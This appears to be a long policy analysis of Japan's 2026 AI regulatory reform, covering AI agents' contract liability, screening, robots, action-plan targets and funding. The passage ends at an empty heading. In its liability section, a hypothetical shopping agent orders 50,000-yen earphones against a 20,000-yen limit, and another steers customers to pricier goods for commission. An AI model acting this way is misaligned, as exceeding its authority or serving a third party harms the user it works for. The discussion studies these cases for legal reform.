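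The case for licensing is strongest when a client can't tell good advice from bad. A lawyer who makes a serious mistake may face a claim for damages and discipline by the bar association, while an AI company may have excluded most of its liability in its terms of use. But many people with a small legal or tax problem never consult a professional because it costs too much, and without AI they would get no advice. The Justice Ministry wrote its guidance for business services, so it is little help to a company that wants to serve a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit.

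### When an AI agent spends too much

The reform panel is also studying who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract on someone's behalf. Officials gave the panel a hypothetical case in which a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for up to 20,000 yen and allows it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts the order. One company provides the agent to the customer, and another developed its ordering function.

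Under the Civil Code, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and each has to express somebody's intention. The agent can't have an intention in the legal sense because it isn't a legal person, and the customer never wanted to spend 50,000 yen. But a court could treat the agent as a tool and hold that the customer, by setting it up and allowing it to pay, adopted whatever order it sent, much as people are generally bound by a form they sign without reading. The customer would then have a contract for 50,000 yen and would need legal grounds to get out of it.

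Article 95, on mistake, lets a person cancel a deal if what they expressed didn't match what they intended and the mistake was important to the deal. A price two and a half times the limit would probably count. But the rule fits a customer who types an extra zero better than one whose software ignored a clear instruction.

The customer generally loses the right to cancel if the mistake came from gross negligence, unless the shop knew about the mistake, should obviously have known or made the same one. It is unclear whether letting an agent pay without a separate spending limit counts as gross negligence. A special law on online consumer contracts protects consumers who order something by mistake, even through gross negligence, if the shop gave them no chance to confirm the order. But the law is written for consumers following instructions on a screen, and it is unclear how it applies if the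 agent pressed the "confirm" button itself or never used a screen.

**Exceeding authority.** A court could instead compare the agent to a human representative. Under article 99, a contract that a representative makes within their authority binds the person they act for. Here, the agent was authorized to spend only 20,000 yen. Under article 110, the customer may still have to pay if the shop had good reason to believe the representative had the necessary authority. The order came with a valid account and payment details, and the shop could not see the limit, so its claim looks strong. The claim would be weaker if the agent had ordered 50 pairs for a private home.

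If the shop had no such reason, the contract doesn't bind the customer unless the customer approves it afterwards. The shop can then sometimes claim the money from a human representative, but not from an AI agent, which owns nothing.

The two comparisons lead to nearly opposite results from the same facts.

| How a court treats the agent | Likely result | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| As the customer's tool | The customer cancels because of the mistake and returns the earphones | The customer was grossly negligent |
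| As the customer's representative | The customer pays 50,000 yen | The shop had reason to doubt the agent's authority |

Whoever bears the loss may try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent, and that company may then seek it from the developer. Officials said the developer should design the function properly, the provider should design and explain the service properly, and the customer should manage identity details and permissions and check individual purchases. They did not decide who pays for the earphones, because that depends on the contracts and the circumstances.

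Few people would sue over 30,000 yen. Customers usually have eight days to return goods bought online at their own expense, unless the shop has announced a different policy. The legal uncertainty is more serious when a factory's agent orders materials worth 30 million yen, or when thousands of customers are affected by the same fault.

The panel will also look at insurance, accident investigations, trade between two AI agents and whether the Product Liability Act could apply. That act covers physical goods but not software by itself, so it may be more useful when a robot injures someone than when an AI agent places an expensive order. Victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm because they can't see how the AI reached its decision. Officials warned of a "responsibility vacuum" in which nobody is held responsible for the damage.

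In his October paper, Furukawa also wanted the government to clarify whether agents that make payments on their own could use stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, in place of money.

### Maruyama's proposals and the consumer's side

Maruyama told the reform council on 22 October that dealing with this legal uncertainty was urgent. Her simplest proposal was to design agents so that a person always confirms before a contract or payment. In the earphones case, the customer would see the price and refuse, and the rules on intention would apply much as they do now.

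She recognised that confirmation doesn't suit transactions that have to happen quickly. For those, she proposed ensuring that AI can assess the terms of a contract, that others don't deceive it, and that another AI can control a runaway agent. She also called for records of what the AI did, and for rules on who bears the risk of unexpected behaviour and how to divide liability.

Even in ordinary shopping, if an agent asks customers to confirm every purchase, they will get used to agreeing without reading, and a careless "yes" leaves them in a worse legal position than before. As a simple compromise, the payment system could block anything above the customer's limit and ask for confirmation only then. The agent couldn't bypass the block, and the shop would learn at once that something was wrong.

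The Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, has a separate expert panel on these problems. Tokutsu, a professor, told the panel that AI companies and their users can have conflicting interests, according to a headline that Nihon Jiji Shimbun cites. For example, a company that earns commission from shops might build an agent that picks 19,000-yen earphones when a 9,000-yen pair would do. The agent would have kept to the budget, so the rules on exceeding authority wouldn't help the customer. Maruyama's idea of protecting AI from deception wouldn't help either, since the customer's own agent would be acting against the customer's interests.

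The reform panel planned to hold its second meeting on 3 December. Officials wanted the panel's basic approach to licensed work to be ready for the reform council's meeting that month, but expected the study of contracts and liability to continue until about June 2027. They said they wanted to discuss the problem without waiting for particular services to appear. Until the study ends, a company that launches such an agent has to guess how a Japanese court would treat it.

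### Screening images and pavement robots

In health checks that local governments run for residents, at least two doctors must read each screening image, such as a chest X-ray. The health ministry is considering letting one doctor read each image if accuracy doesn't fall, and its work on this includes testing a procedure that uses AI.

Some illustrative numbers show what the ministry would need to test. Suppose each doctor misses 10% of cancers and the patient gets a further examination if either doctor sees something. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, together they miss:

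10% × 10% = 1%

One doctor working with an AI system that also misses 10% would do equally well, again if their mistakes are unrelated. But both may overlook the same small, faint tumours. If they miss exactly the same ones, the AI adds nothing and the pair misses 10% instead of 1%. The doctor may also look less carefully after seeing that the AI found nothing. An AI system that is as accurate as a doctor may therefore not be a good replacement for the second doctor. The ministry has to test the doctor and the AI together, and should also count false alarms, since they lead to unnecessary examinations.

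Robots that walk along pavements, for instance to deliver parcels, faced a different kind of rule. On 29 June Takaichi complained that existing regulations restricted even trials and so discouraged investment, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She wanted the government to clarify how the robots fit into vehicle law and when the police should permit them to use the road. In August the National Police Agency issued a notice with new criteria for permits. This took about two months and did not require a new law, which supports the idea that many obstacles come from how existing laws are interpreted. However, the notice covers only trials, and a delivery company needs to know it can keep running a service after the trial ends.

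### Ministries working against each other

Makiko Nakamuro, who had served on the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council in its previous term, told the reform council that the government had been making "contradictory decisions" about physical AI. She said the ministry leading investment was urging companies to move ahead, but companies could not get permission for trials. She wanted clarity about who is in charge when several ministries share responsibility, and a way to revise rules as the technology develops.

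Each ministry may be acting sensibly by its own standards. Officials who promote robots get credit for investment, while those who approve trials get blamed if a robot knocks someone over. Common principles could give the officials approving trials something to rely on, such as an agreed safety test, but they won't help much if each ministry interprets them on its own.

Nakamuro now has some power to act on her criticism. On 27 November the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council made her head of its 15-member working group on AI and digital matters. The group's agenda for the rest of the year includes licensed work, easier trials of physical AI, shopping by AI agents and the new check on analogue rules. The full council aims to make its recommendations around May 2027. Takaichi asked it to prioritise measures that would put the growth strategy into practice, according to News On Japan's *Japan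 Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

Both this group and the reform panel are therefore considering licensed work. Their parent councils have promised to cooperate, and Nakamuro and Yutaka Matsuo belong to both councils, which should reduce the confusion. But there is still no single office that can give a final answer to a company that wants to sell an AI patent service.

Soichiro Takashima, the mayor of Fukuoka and a member of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, proposed a more radical solution. The government would stop using detailed orders to prescribe how people must achieve a law's purpose, and would allow anything the law doesn't expressly ban or restrict. For example, a rule on bridges would require the owner to find dangerous cracks in time, without specifying who or what has to look for them.

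This would mean ministries don't have to rewrite thousands of rules each time technology improves. But the bridge's owner would have to make the difficult judgement of whether an AI inspection is good enough, and may not know. In the largest group of submissions to the government, companies asked for standards, and many of them would probably still want an official test to follow even if the law let them choose their own.

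## The action plan and the picture of 2030 in the interim report of 7 December 2026

The reform council met at the prime minister's office on 7 December, compiled its interim report and drew up the action plan, more than three weeks before Takaichi's deadline. Jiji Press reports that the plan includes numerical targets for the effects the government wants from AI and digital technology in medical care, nursing care and construction.

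Jiji's report doesn't give the targets for the industries the council chose, though the industries are known. It has no starting figures or dates for the targets, and doesn't mention which AI tools the government has in mind, which ministries are responsible or how much money is available. Neither the text of the plan nor a fuller account of it has turned up.

The targets also seem to cover more than Takaichi asked for. She wanted a plan to speed up the use of AI, but a hospital could help to meet a target for "AI and digital technologies" by replacing paper charts with an ordinary database. The government could therefore meet a target without learning whether AI had helped. The wider scope may still be sensible, since patients don't care which technology shortened their wait and AI needs digital records to work from.

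All three industries were on Furukawa's October list of those with severe labour shortages. Transport was also on the list, and he wanted to help small businesses too. Jiji mentions neither transport nor small businesses, but the council may still have included measures for them without setting numerical targets.

Akazawa, the economy minister, was in charge of compiling the plan, but the health ministry supervises hospitals and care homes, and the land and transport ministry supervises builders. Those two ministries can do the most to change how these industries work. For instance, the government sets most prices for medical and nursing care through public insurance, so it can reward providers that use technology well.

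### What a target for care homes could require

Paperwork is a likely place to start. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi told ministries on 10 July to use AI for workplace record-keeping and to support decisions, in ways that could be extended to other fields.

To see how much work such a target involves, suppose the government wants the care homes in one prefecture to save 5% of all working hours by using AI for their records. The prefecture has 300 homes, each with 40 staff who work 160 hours a month. The staff work 1,920,000 hours a month in total, so the homes would have to save 96,000 of them each month.

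Suppose also that staff spend 15% of their time on records and that AI halves it. The saving at each home is then:

40 staff × 160 hours × 15% × 50% = 480 hours a month

That is equivalent to three full-time jobs. Dividing 96,000 by 480 gives 200 homes, two thirds of the total. The result changes a lot if the tool works less well or fewer people use it.

| What happens in the homes | Hours saved per home each month | Homes needed |
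|---|---|---|
| All staff use the tool, and it halves the time they spend on records | 480 | 200 |
| All staff use it, but checking its drafts cuts the saving to a third | 320 | 300 |
| Only half of the staff use it, and it halves their time on records | 240 | 400 |

In the last case, the prefecture has only 300 homes, so it would miss the target even if every home bought the tool and a survey of managers showed 100% adoption.

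Even the first case is demanding. If about 9% of the homes already used AI, roughly the rate that health, care and welfare workers reported in 2025, the prefecture would start with 27 homes. To reach 200 in four years, it would have to add more than 40 homes a year and get all their staff to use the tool.

Saving time on records would not be enough for one of these homes to reach the 17.2% cut in working time that the Cabinet Office cites for the whole economy. That cut would be about 1,100 hours a month, and the home's staff spend only 960 hours a month on records. The home would also need, for example, sensors that reduce the number of night rounds, or machines that help lift residents.

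The home then has to decide how to use the time. It may not be able to manage with fewer people, because nursing homes generally need at least one nurse or carer for every three residents, whatever software they use. It could give residents more attention or cut overtime, which are both worthwhile but don't reduce the number of carers it needs. The labour shortage eases most where a home can now open beds it had left empty for lack of staff.

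### Whether the targets measure results

Jiji calls the targets "intended effects", which suggests that they measure results and not just how many workplaces have adopted AI. That would be consistent with Furukawa's October paper, in which he proposed that the AI Basic Plan measure results, such as cuts in working hours, alongside adoption, according to Akinai. But a ministry could also call a rise in the number of hospitals using AI an "effect" of its policy, so the phrase alone doesn't confirm that the targets measure results.

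The following examples of what the government might count in each industry illustrate the difference but do not come from the plan.

| Industry | Adoption | Time saved | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Hospitals with an AI tool for records | Fewer hours of writing per nurse | Shorter waits for patients |
| Nursing care | Homes with the same kind of tool | Fewer hours of writing per carer | More residents cared for, with no loss of quality |
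| Construction | Builders that plan work with AI | Fewer hours of work per building | More repairs finished on time |

Akiko Murakami of AISI had called adoption and efficiency means, not ends. By her standard, a target for hours saved is still a target for a means, though it is much better than a target for the number of software licences. People want the final results, but these are slow to appear and have many causes. For example, a care home may fill its vacancies because a nearby home has closed, rather than because it uses AI.

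The most practical choice is probably to track time saved every year and pair it with at least one final result. The pairing also discourages cheating, because a home that has to cut the hours it spends on records can do so by writing worse ones, and an inspector who looks only at the hours would count that as a success.

How officials collect the figures is nearly as important. The Digital Agency asked Gennai's users to estimate their own savings, which is easy but unreliable. In the care example, the health ministry could time staff in a sample of homes before and after they get the tool, and compare the results with those from homes still waiting for it. The government can't equip every home at once, so it will have a comparison group.

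Japan recently met a training target that measured too little. In fiscal 2022 the government set out to train 2.3 million people in digital skills within five years. It met the target a year early, with a total of 2.435 million by the end of fiscal 2025, including some provisional figures, according to Akinai (2026), in *デジタル人材「230万人」は1年前倒しで達成、次は質を問う* ("Target of 2.3 Million Digital Workers Met a Year Early, with Quality Next"). But the total did not distinguish between people who finished a course and returned to the same job and those who became programmers.

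The Digital Agency's review panel is considering a different kind of target for fiscal 2027 onwards that takes account of whether people find work and earn more, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *次期デジタル人材目標、「230万人」型から就業・処遇へ* (2026) ("Next Digital Skills Target to Shift to Jobs and Pay"). It would be a pity if the action plan repeated the earlier kind of target in hospitals.

In April 2026, a member of an economy ministry working group made a similar complaint about a draft plan for public and private investment in digital technology and cybersecurity. The member said there was little basis for treating the target numbers as success, according to the ministry's *第2回 デジタル・サイバーセキュリティワーキンググループ 議事要旨* (2026) (summary of the group's second meeting). The same concern applies to any target in the action plan. If a ministry promises to save builders 10% of their time, it should be able to explain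 why 10% is enough, perhaps by comparing it with the number of builders due to retire.

The council set these targets before the government had decided how to measure AX. The second AI Basic Plan requires benchmarks and monitoring, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports, but the working group on metrics has until March 2027 to choose them. Officials will then have to fit the December targets into the new system or keep two sets of numbers.

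A separate group of five people is looking at how AI affects work, education, and mental and physical health. These effects also matter for the targets. If nurses save an hour of writing and spend it on harder cases without a break, the hospital becomes more efficient, but more of its nurses may leave.

### Transport

Ministers had already put much of their transport work on a slower schedule. Kihara set no year-end deadline for measures on self-driving vehicles. The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is also considering these vehicles and robotaxis, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, but its recommendations aren't due until about May 2027.

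Much work remains. On 7 July Kihara called for changes to the rules on self-driving, a system for finding the causes of accidents, and a design for the whole network that includes traffic control, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He also wanted public bodies and others to buy vehicles in bulk. If ten towns together ordered 20 identical self-driving buses, instead of each ordering two to its own specifications, the manufacturer would have a reason to set up a production line, and the price should fall.

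Self-driving vehicles save labour only when one person can look after several of them. If a town replaces 12 bus drivers with 12 people watching screens, the job is more comfortable but still takes 12 people. If each supervisor can handle three buses, the town needs only four. The number of buses one person can supervise depends on how often the buses need help, which is one reason trials are important.

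Haulage companies can already use AI to combine loads, plan routes or book warehouse time slots so that drivers don't queue. None of this requires a new traffic law. If the action plan does leave out transport, the government has missed some of the quickest gains from AI.

### Small businesses

Akazawa told the reform council in October that digital transformation had required programming languages, while AX needs "only Japanese", Akinai reports. He suggested that for a small company, using AI has the same effect as hiring young office workers from a big city.

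Much of this is true. The owner of a six-person building company can now explain in ordinary Japanese how she prices a job and ask an AI agent to write a program that turns her measurements into an estimate. A few years ago she would have had to pay a software company, and probably wouldn't have bothered. If she spends ten hours a week on estimates and invoices and AI saves her four, she can spend another half day on site, where her business is short of people.

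But a new employee also learns how the business works. He notices that one customer always pays late and that another's drawings are never to scale. An AI system learns these things only if somebody writes them down or connects it to records that contain them, and in small companies the owner often hasn't written them down. The owner also has to spot a wrong estimate before it goes out. An estimate that is 20% too low on a large job could cost her more than she saves in a year by reducing paperwork.

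Akazawa's comparison also fits office work better than the jobs many small companies are trying to fill, such as plasterer, cook and carer. AI on a computer helps these companies mainly by taking paperwork away from the skilled people they already have.

Support for small businesses should therefore pay for more than software licences. A few days with an adviser who goes through the owner's week and picks two or three tasks for AI might do more good, although advisers are also scarce and the government can't send one to every company.

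Two experts on the reform council also raised the subject at its first meeting. Yutaka Matsuo included the spread of AI to small and medium-sized companies among 11 aims for 2030, and Kyoko Yoshinaga asked for support for small companies and start-ups, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

### The picture of Japan in 2030

The interim report was also meant to contain the picture of AX. Jiji's account of 7 December does not mention it, and no December version has been found. The best guide to it is the draft that Cabinet Office officials showed the AI strategy panel on 26 October. They described the current state of four areas of the country and what should have changed in each by 2030, with one example from each of the last three. The table follows the account in Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

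| Area | Now | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Officials spend much of their time checking documents, and collecting and copying information | AI handles routine work, and support reaches people who haven't applied for it |
| Industry (manufacturing) | Skilled workers and individual factories keep their knowledge and data to themselves | Companies connect this knowledge, and AI and robots use it |
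| Daily life (medicine) | Medical staff carry a heavy burden of paperwork | AI helps write nursing records and referral letters |
| Crisis management (disasters) | Emergency services wait for someone to report a problem | AI detects it early and starts the first response |

The draft and the action plan don't match very well. Medicine appears in both, but construction has a numerical target and no example in the draft, while manufacturing has an example and no reported target. A proposal in Furukawa's October paper could fix this mismatch. It calls for an "AX blueprint" for each of eight fields, including construction, logistics, farming, and medical and nursing care.

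Most public benefits in Japan go only to people who apply, so those who don't know about a benefit, or can't bring themselves to fill in the forms, get nothing. Officials want to replace this with what they call "proactive benefits". A city would connect the data it already holds, use AI to find residents who qualify, and then pay them or offer them help without waiting for an application.

Most residents don't qualify for any given benefit, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. In an imaginary city of 100,000 households, 5,000 are entitled to a benefit and 4,000 apply. An AI system that finds 95% of those entitled would reach 4,750 households, 750 more than applied. If it also wrongly selected 1% of the other 95,000, that would add 950 households, and about one in six on its list would be there by mistake.

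If the city paid everyone on the list automatically, it would have to ask 950 families for the money back. It could instead send each household a message with the details filled in and ask it to confirm them. This would keep most of the benefit of the system, though a few people would ignore the message. The city would also have to keep accepting ordinary applications, because the system would miss 250 entitled households, who might assume they didn't qualify because they hadn't received a message.

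AI may hardly be necessary for simple benefits. If a family qualifies by having a child under three and an income below a set level, an ordinary program can check this from linked records. The government also wants to write laws and decision criteria as code that AI and other systems can consult, and officials gave benefit applications as an example. Murakami warned the panel that such code should leave room for interpretation that protects people. For example, a mother who has fled a violent husband may still be registered at his address, and a program that follows the register could pay her benefit to him.

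Connecting factories to share knowledge could prevent a lot of waste. If a car maker finds that certain gears wear out early, and the steel company can see the data, the two may trace the fault to one furnace within a day. A robot could also learn from the best welder in ten factories instead of one.

The main obstacle is that companies have reasons to keep such data private. A supplier that shows a customer how quickly it makes a part may soon face a demand for a lower price, and a manufacturer that has spent thirty years perfecting a process won't want to reveal it to a rival. Under the second AI Basic Plan, the government is to build systems for connecting data in government, semi-public services and industry, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. These systems will solve the technical half of the problem, but companies will still need agreements on who may use the data and who gets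 paid when someone else profits from it.

Matsuo wants Japan to go further and export its craft skills inside AI and robots. That could earn money from the knowledge of people who are about to retire, so they have good reason to ask for a share of that money before they are filmed using their hands.

AI-drafted medical records are the most modest part of the picture of 2030, and the technology already exists. A nurse describes a patient's condition aloud, AI turns her words into a record, and she checks it. She has to check carefully, because a missing "not" in a note about an allergy could kill someone.

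Under the government's definition, this is ordinary use of AI, not AX. A hospital that rebuilt its procedures would first decide which records it needs. It might have staff enter each fact once, then use it for the nursing record, the referral letter and the insurance claim. If the patient moved to another hospital, the record would go too. Yoshinaga raised the sharing of medical data at the reform council. Without it, even if AI writes the referral letter quickly, a doctor at the next hospital will still have to read it and retype parts of it.

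Officials want to use AI to respond to disasters earlier. It would analyse damage and traffic, support decisions by people on the ground and send residents information that fits their situation. After an earthquake, the worst-hit places are sometimes the last to call for help because the telephones are down. AI could compare camera images, traffic data and sensor readings to detect, for example, that no vehicle has left a certain valley for an hour.

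"Automatic first response" covers actions with very different risks. Sending a drone to look at the valley does little harm if the alarm is false, but sending the district's only ambulance could leave someone else without one. Officials asked the panel what society should entrust to AI, what people should do themselves, who is responsible for the outcome and who steps in when something goes wrong. An emergency service has to answer those questions for each action before the earthquake. It also has to keep working if the power cut disables both the telephones and the AI. Murakami asked the government to combine change with continuity, and a lack of continuity would do the most harm in a disaster.

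Akio Yamaguchi, the chair of IBM Japan, raised the risk of a slower interruption to AI supply at the reform council. He called AI a strategic resource like oil and divided it into five layers: applications, models, data, computing power, and data centres with their electricity. He wanted domestic development, several suppliers and cooperation with friendly countries in each layer. If a city runs its benefits and emergency calls on one foreign model by 2030, a dispute over the model's price or terms becomes a problem for every resident.

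### The burden on local governments

Much of this picture would depend on town halls, because they handle most of the benefits, records and evacuations that people deal with. The two heads of local government on the reform council supported the use of AI, but both asked the national government for help. Tsugumasa Muraoka, the governor of Yamaguchi, said his prefecture was already working on AI agents in its offices and trials of self-driving vehicles, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. He wanted national and local government to share a digital system, such as Gennai.

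Takahiro Sato, the mayor of Yamagata, asked for funding and a cheap shared system. He also said the government should use everyday examples to show residents how AI will improve their lives. People who hear mostly about data leaks have little reason to welcome a plan to connect their records.

The way local governments protect data makes proactive benefits particularly hard to provide. They keep separate networks for work involving residents' identity numbers, ordinary office work and the internet. Many of the best AI services run on the internet, while the tax and family data needed to find people who qualify for help are on the most protected network. Copying the data to the internet-connected network would defeat the purpose of separating the networks. A city can instead run a model inside the protected network, which costs more, or use an approved secure connection.

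Without the national standards and safety information that Muraoka and Sato requested, each local government has to judge for itself whether an AI service is safe. Japan has roughly 1,700 cities, towns and villages. If each spent 200 hours checking the same service, the total would be 340,000 hours, or nearly 190 years of full-time work for one person. One careful national assessment would take a tiny fraction of that time and would probably be better than most of the local ones.

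Small towns often have nobody to do the checking. The single IT officer Furukawa mentioned in his October paper may spend the day resetting passwords and replacing printers. Furukawa suggested a body or arrangement, drawing on existing examples such as Tokyo's, to take over functions that local governments can't manage alone. He also raised the possibility of offering Gennai to local governments and sending them specialists.

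A shared service has been under discussion since at least December 2025, when the Digital Agency wrote in a draft plan that the shortage of people to run local government was quickly becoming serious. The agency planned to collect laws, white papers and almost 80 years of the official gazette, and to let local governments try an AI tool that searches and analyses part of this material. A clerk could ask the tool whether a rule from 1974 still applies instead of telephoning a ministry.

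The agency expected to develop and test that tool during fiscal 2026 and 2027, so the work could last until March 2028. Searching public documents is the easier task, because it involves no personal data. If local governments wait that long for a shared search tool, they will have less than three years left to connect residents' records, test a system that decides who needs help and train staff to deal with its mistakes. Murakami wanted the body coordinating AX across ministries to have real authority, and working with the networks, standards and budgets of 1,700 local governments would be a good test of that authority.

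## Robots, public money and the timetable to June 2027

The government has not published a budget for the action plan. The very large sums in news reports about Japan's AI policy come from the growth strategy, and most are estimates of what companies might invest by 2040 in things like chip factories and robots. If the action plan includes advisers for small builders or record-keeping software for care homes, ministries will probably have to pay for them from their ordinary budgets for fiscal 2027, which starts in April.

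### The 370 trillion yen roadmap

The investment roadmap covers 62 products and technologies in the growth strategy's 17 fields. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi said on 24 June 2026 that the public and private investment "expected" in all 62 would exceed 370 trillion yen by 2040. She did not say how much would be public money. The headline *Japan's PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (The Business Times, 2026) is misleading because the total depends mostly on decisions companies have yet to make.

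Spread over 15 years, 370 trillion yen is about 25 trillion a year. That is about a quarter of companies' annual investment in Japan, which recently rose above 100 trillion yen. But the total does not show how much of the investment would be new. A chip factory that a company was going to build anyway counts towards the 370 trillion without adding anything to growth.

Officials prepared the roadmap through 17 working groups, which met 54 times and involved 186 people from industry and elsewhere. In one field they also interviewed almost 100 people from private companies. Asking companies is a good way to learn what they want to build, but it is less reliable for predicting what they will build, since a company hoping for support has a reason to describe big plans.

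The government hopes to attract 10.5 trillion yen of investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040. It also gives a figure of 78.5 trillion yen, but 68 trillion of that is for the semiconductors central to these systems. Quoting the larger figure as investment in robots therefore overstates the amount more than sevenfold.

Officials expect physical AI to have "economic ripple effects" of 144.4 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports, or almost 14 yen for every yen invested. Figures of this kind usually add up sales along the supply chain, so this one is not a forecast of how much bigger the economy will be. The total may count a factory's purchase of a robot, the robot maker's purchase of a motor and the motor maker's purchase of magnets, even though the robot's price already includes the motor and the magnets.

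### A special account and its bonds

Most of the public money is to come from a new section of the budget that Takaichi calls the "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment frame. Ministries can request as much as they need, without the usual ceiling, and support will normally follow a multi-year plan. In *骨太方針 2026 のポイント* ("Key Points of the 2026 Basic Policy", 2026), the economist Takuya Hoshino of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute describes the wider fiscal policy as a shift towards growth.

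Within this frame, the government plans a special account for fields especially important to economic security. A special account keeps certain income and spending apart from the general budget. In June, Takaichi said the account would issue bonds with a definite source of repayment, but she did not name the source. She named it on 6 November, after the Bank of Japan decided to speed up its sales of exchange-traded funds, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

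These funds hold shares in many companies and are traded on the stock exchange. The central bank spent years buying them to support the economy, and they are now worth far more than it paid. At the pace it chose in September 2025, selling them all would have taken more than a century.

The new arrangement has four steps:

1. The bank sells the funds faster and makes a larger profit each year.
2. The government assigns the extra profit to the special account.
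3. Instead of waiting for the profit, the government borrows against it by issuing "bridging bonds", and uses the money to support investment.
4. It repays the bonds as the profits arrive.

Borrowing first lets the government promise several years of support at once. Takaichi left the account's detailed design and the list of projects to the budget process, so it is not yet certain that robotics will receive funding.

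An economist could object that the extra profit isn't new money, because the Bank of Japan already hands most of its profits to the government. If the bank sells a fund in 2028 instead of 2060, the government gets the gain earlier but loses the later gain and the dividends in between. Japan also borrows in advance to pay for cutting carbon emissions, but it will repay that debt from new charges on carbon, which bring in money the state would not otherwise have had.

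The profit is also more volatile than the stock market. If the bank paid 40 yen for a fund share that now sells for 100, it makes 60 yen by selling. If the market falls by 30%, the share sells for 70 yen and the profit halves to 30. The government would still owe the bondholders the full amount, so it would have to find the money elsewhere or hope that the bank kept selling in a falling market. Relying on those sales would be awkward because the central bank is supposed to make its own decisions.

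Takaichi answers the first objection by saying that the gains are the "fruit of growth" and that the country should reinvest them in further growth. On the wider concern about debt, she cites a Cabinet Office calculation suggesting that the government could spend around 10 trillion yen more every year, on top of the separately managed money, and still steadily reduce its debt as a share of GDP. She stresses that this is a calculation and not a limit on the budget.

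The arithmetic behind such a claim is roughly:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + new borrowing, apart from interest, as a share of GDP

Growth here includes inflation. Suppose debt is twice GDP and the government pays 1% interest on average. If the economy grows by 3%, the ratio falls from 200% to about 196% before any new borrowing, so the government can borrow almost 4% of GDP without pushing the ratio back above 200%. If growth is 1.5%, it can borrow only 1%. Ten trillion yen is about 1.5% of Japan's GDP, so the plan is affordable in the first case but not in the second.

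The Cabinet Office calculates that the growth strategy will bring 410 trillion yen of additional domestic investment and raise GDP to nearly 1,100 trillion yen in 2040. That would take growth of 3% to 4% a year, including inflation. The argument is partly circular, because it relies on growth to make the spending safe and on the spending to produce that growth. Takaichi has promised to review projects regularly and cut those that attract little investment. This is the best protection against spending that doesn't produce growth, provided ministers are willing to disappoint companies that were counting on the money.

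### What the robot companies asked for

On 12 November Takaichi watched robots at work in the prime minister's office and listened to companies in the physical AI business. The government didn't publish their names. By her account, they made four requests, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists:

- support for Japanese robots and their main parts all the way from research to mass production
- faster development of Japanese AI models for robots
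- a government scheme to help gather data
- help for buyers over several years, to support the first wave of demand

The last request concerns a problem that officials describe in the roadmap. Manufacturers won't build large factories until they are sure of demand, but without those factories, robots stay too expensive to attract enough customers.

Help for buyers could break the circle. Suppose a care home buys a robot for 6 million yen that saves three hours of carrying and cleaning a day, at a labour cost of 1,500 yen an hour. The robot saves about 1.6 million yen a year and, ignoring repairs, pays for itself in a little under four years. That is a long time for a small business to wait, especially if a better model may appear next year. If the government pays half, the wait falls to less than two years. The policy works if early orders lower the price enough for later buyers to keep ordering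 after the subsidy ends.

*ＡＩロボティクス戦略* ("AI Robotics Strategy", 2026), which several ministries drew up in March and amended in May, sets out plans for steady government orders for disaster response, construction and defence. It also proposes making safety certification a condition of support for buyers.

Takaichi told Kiuchi to reflect the companies' requests in the execution plan and to state how much support the government would give, so that companies could plan around it. She also said physical AI would relieve labour shortages and would not take people's jobs.

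### 350,000 robots by 2030

The government presented a draft of the execution plan on 8 December, the day after the reform council drew up the AI action plan. In *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (2026), Jiji Press calls the execution plan an "action plan" as well. The execution plan sets out investment and targets for fiscal 2027 to 2031 and covers 55 products and technologies, 28 of which are priorities.

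The November draft covered 62 products, with 16 priorities. Jiji doesn't explain the change, and officials may have merged some items or counted them differently. If they dropped seven products, the 370 trillion yen total no longer matches the plan. A priority list that includes half of the products also does little to help decide who should get limited public money.

Jiji does not define "AI robot" or say how many are already in use. The most likely definition is the one in the AI Robotics Strategy, which focuses on "multi-purpose" robots that perceive their surroundings, decide what to do, act, and can adapt to different jobs. They may walk on two or four legs or move on wheels, and some have arms. The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars or drones. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement would not count either.

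The wheeled robots that carry plates to tables in many Japanese restaurants are harder to classify, because they find their own way around customers but do only one job. Counting them would give the government a useful head start, since it would otherwise begin close to zero. The table shows the increase needed each year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, using assumed starting numbers.

| AI robots in use at the start of 2027 | Increase needed each year |
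|---|---|
| None | 87,500 |
| 50,000 | 75,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 |

Robots that wear out have to be replaced on top of this. For comparison, Japanese factories install roughly 45,000 conventional industrial robots a year.

In practice, sales would start low and rise. If no robots were in place at the start and sales doubled every year, companies would have to install about 23,000 robots in 2027 and 187,000 in 2030. More than half of the robots would be installed in the final year, so the government could be well behind the average pace in 2028 and still be on course. It could also miss the target badly without knowing until 2030, which is a reason to publish yearly milestones.

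Takaichi told the companies she wanted about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. Nihon Jiji Shimbun could not find that number in the growth strategy, but it is in the AI Robotics Strategy. Reaching 10 million from the 350,000 aimed for in 2030 would require the number in use to grow by about 40% a year.

The economy ministry (METI, 2025) reproduces a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that assumes a multi-purpose robot will cost about $40,000 in Western countries and $30,000 in China, or 6 million and 4.5 million yen at the ministry's exchange rate. At those prices, the 350,000 robots would cost 1.6 to 2.1 trillion yen, which is plausible. Ten million would cost 45 to 60 trillion yen, several times the 10.5 trillion yen of investment in the physical AI roadmap. Either robots will become far cheaper or the roadmap's figure leaves out most of what buyers will spend.

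### What the robots could do

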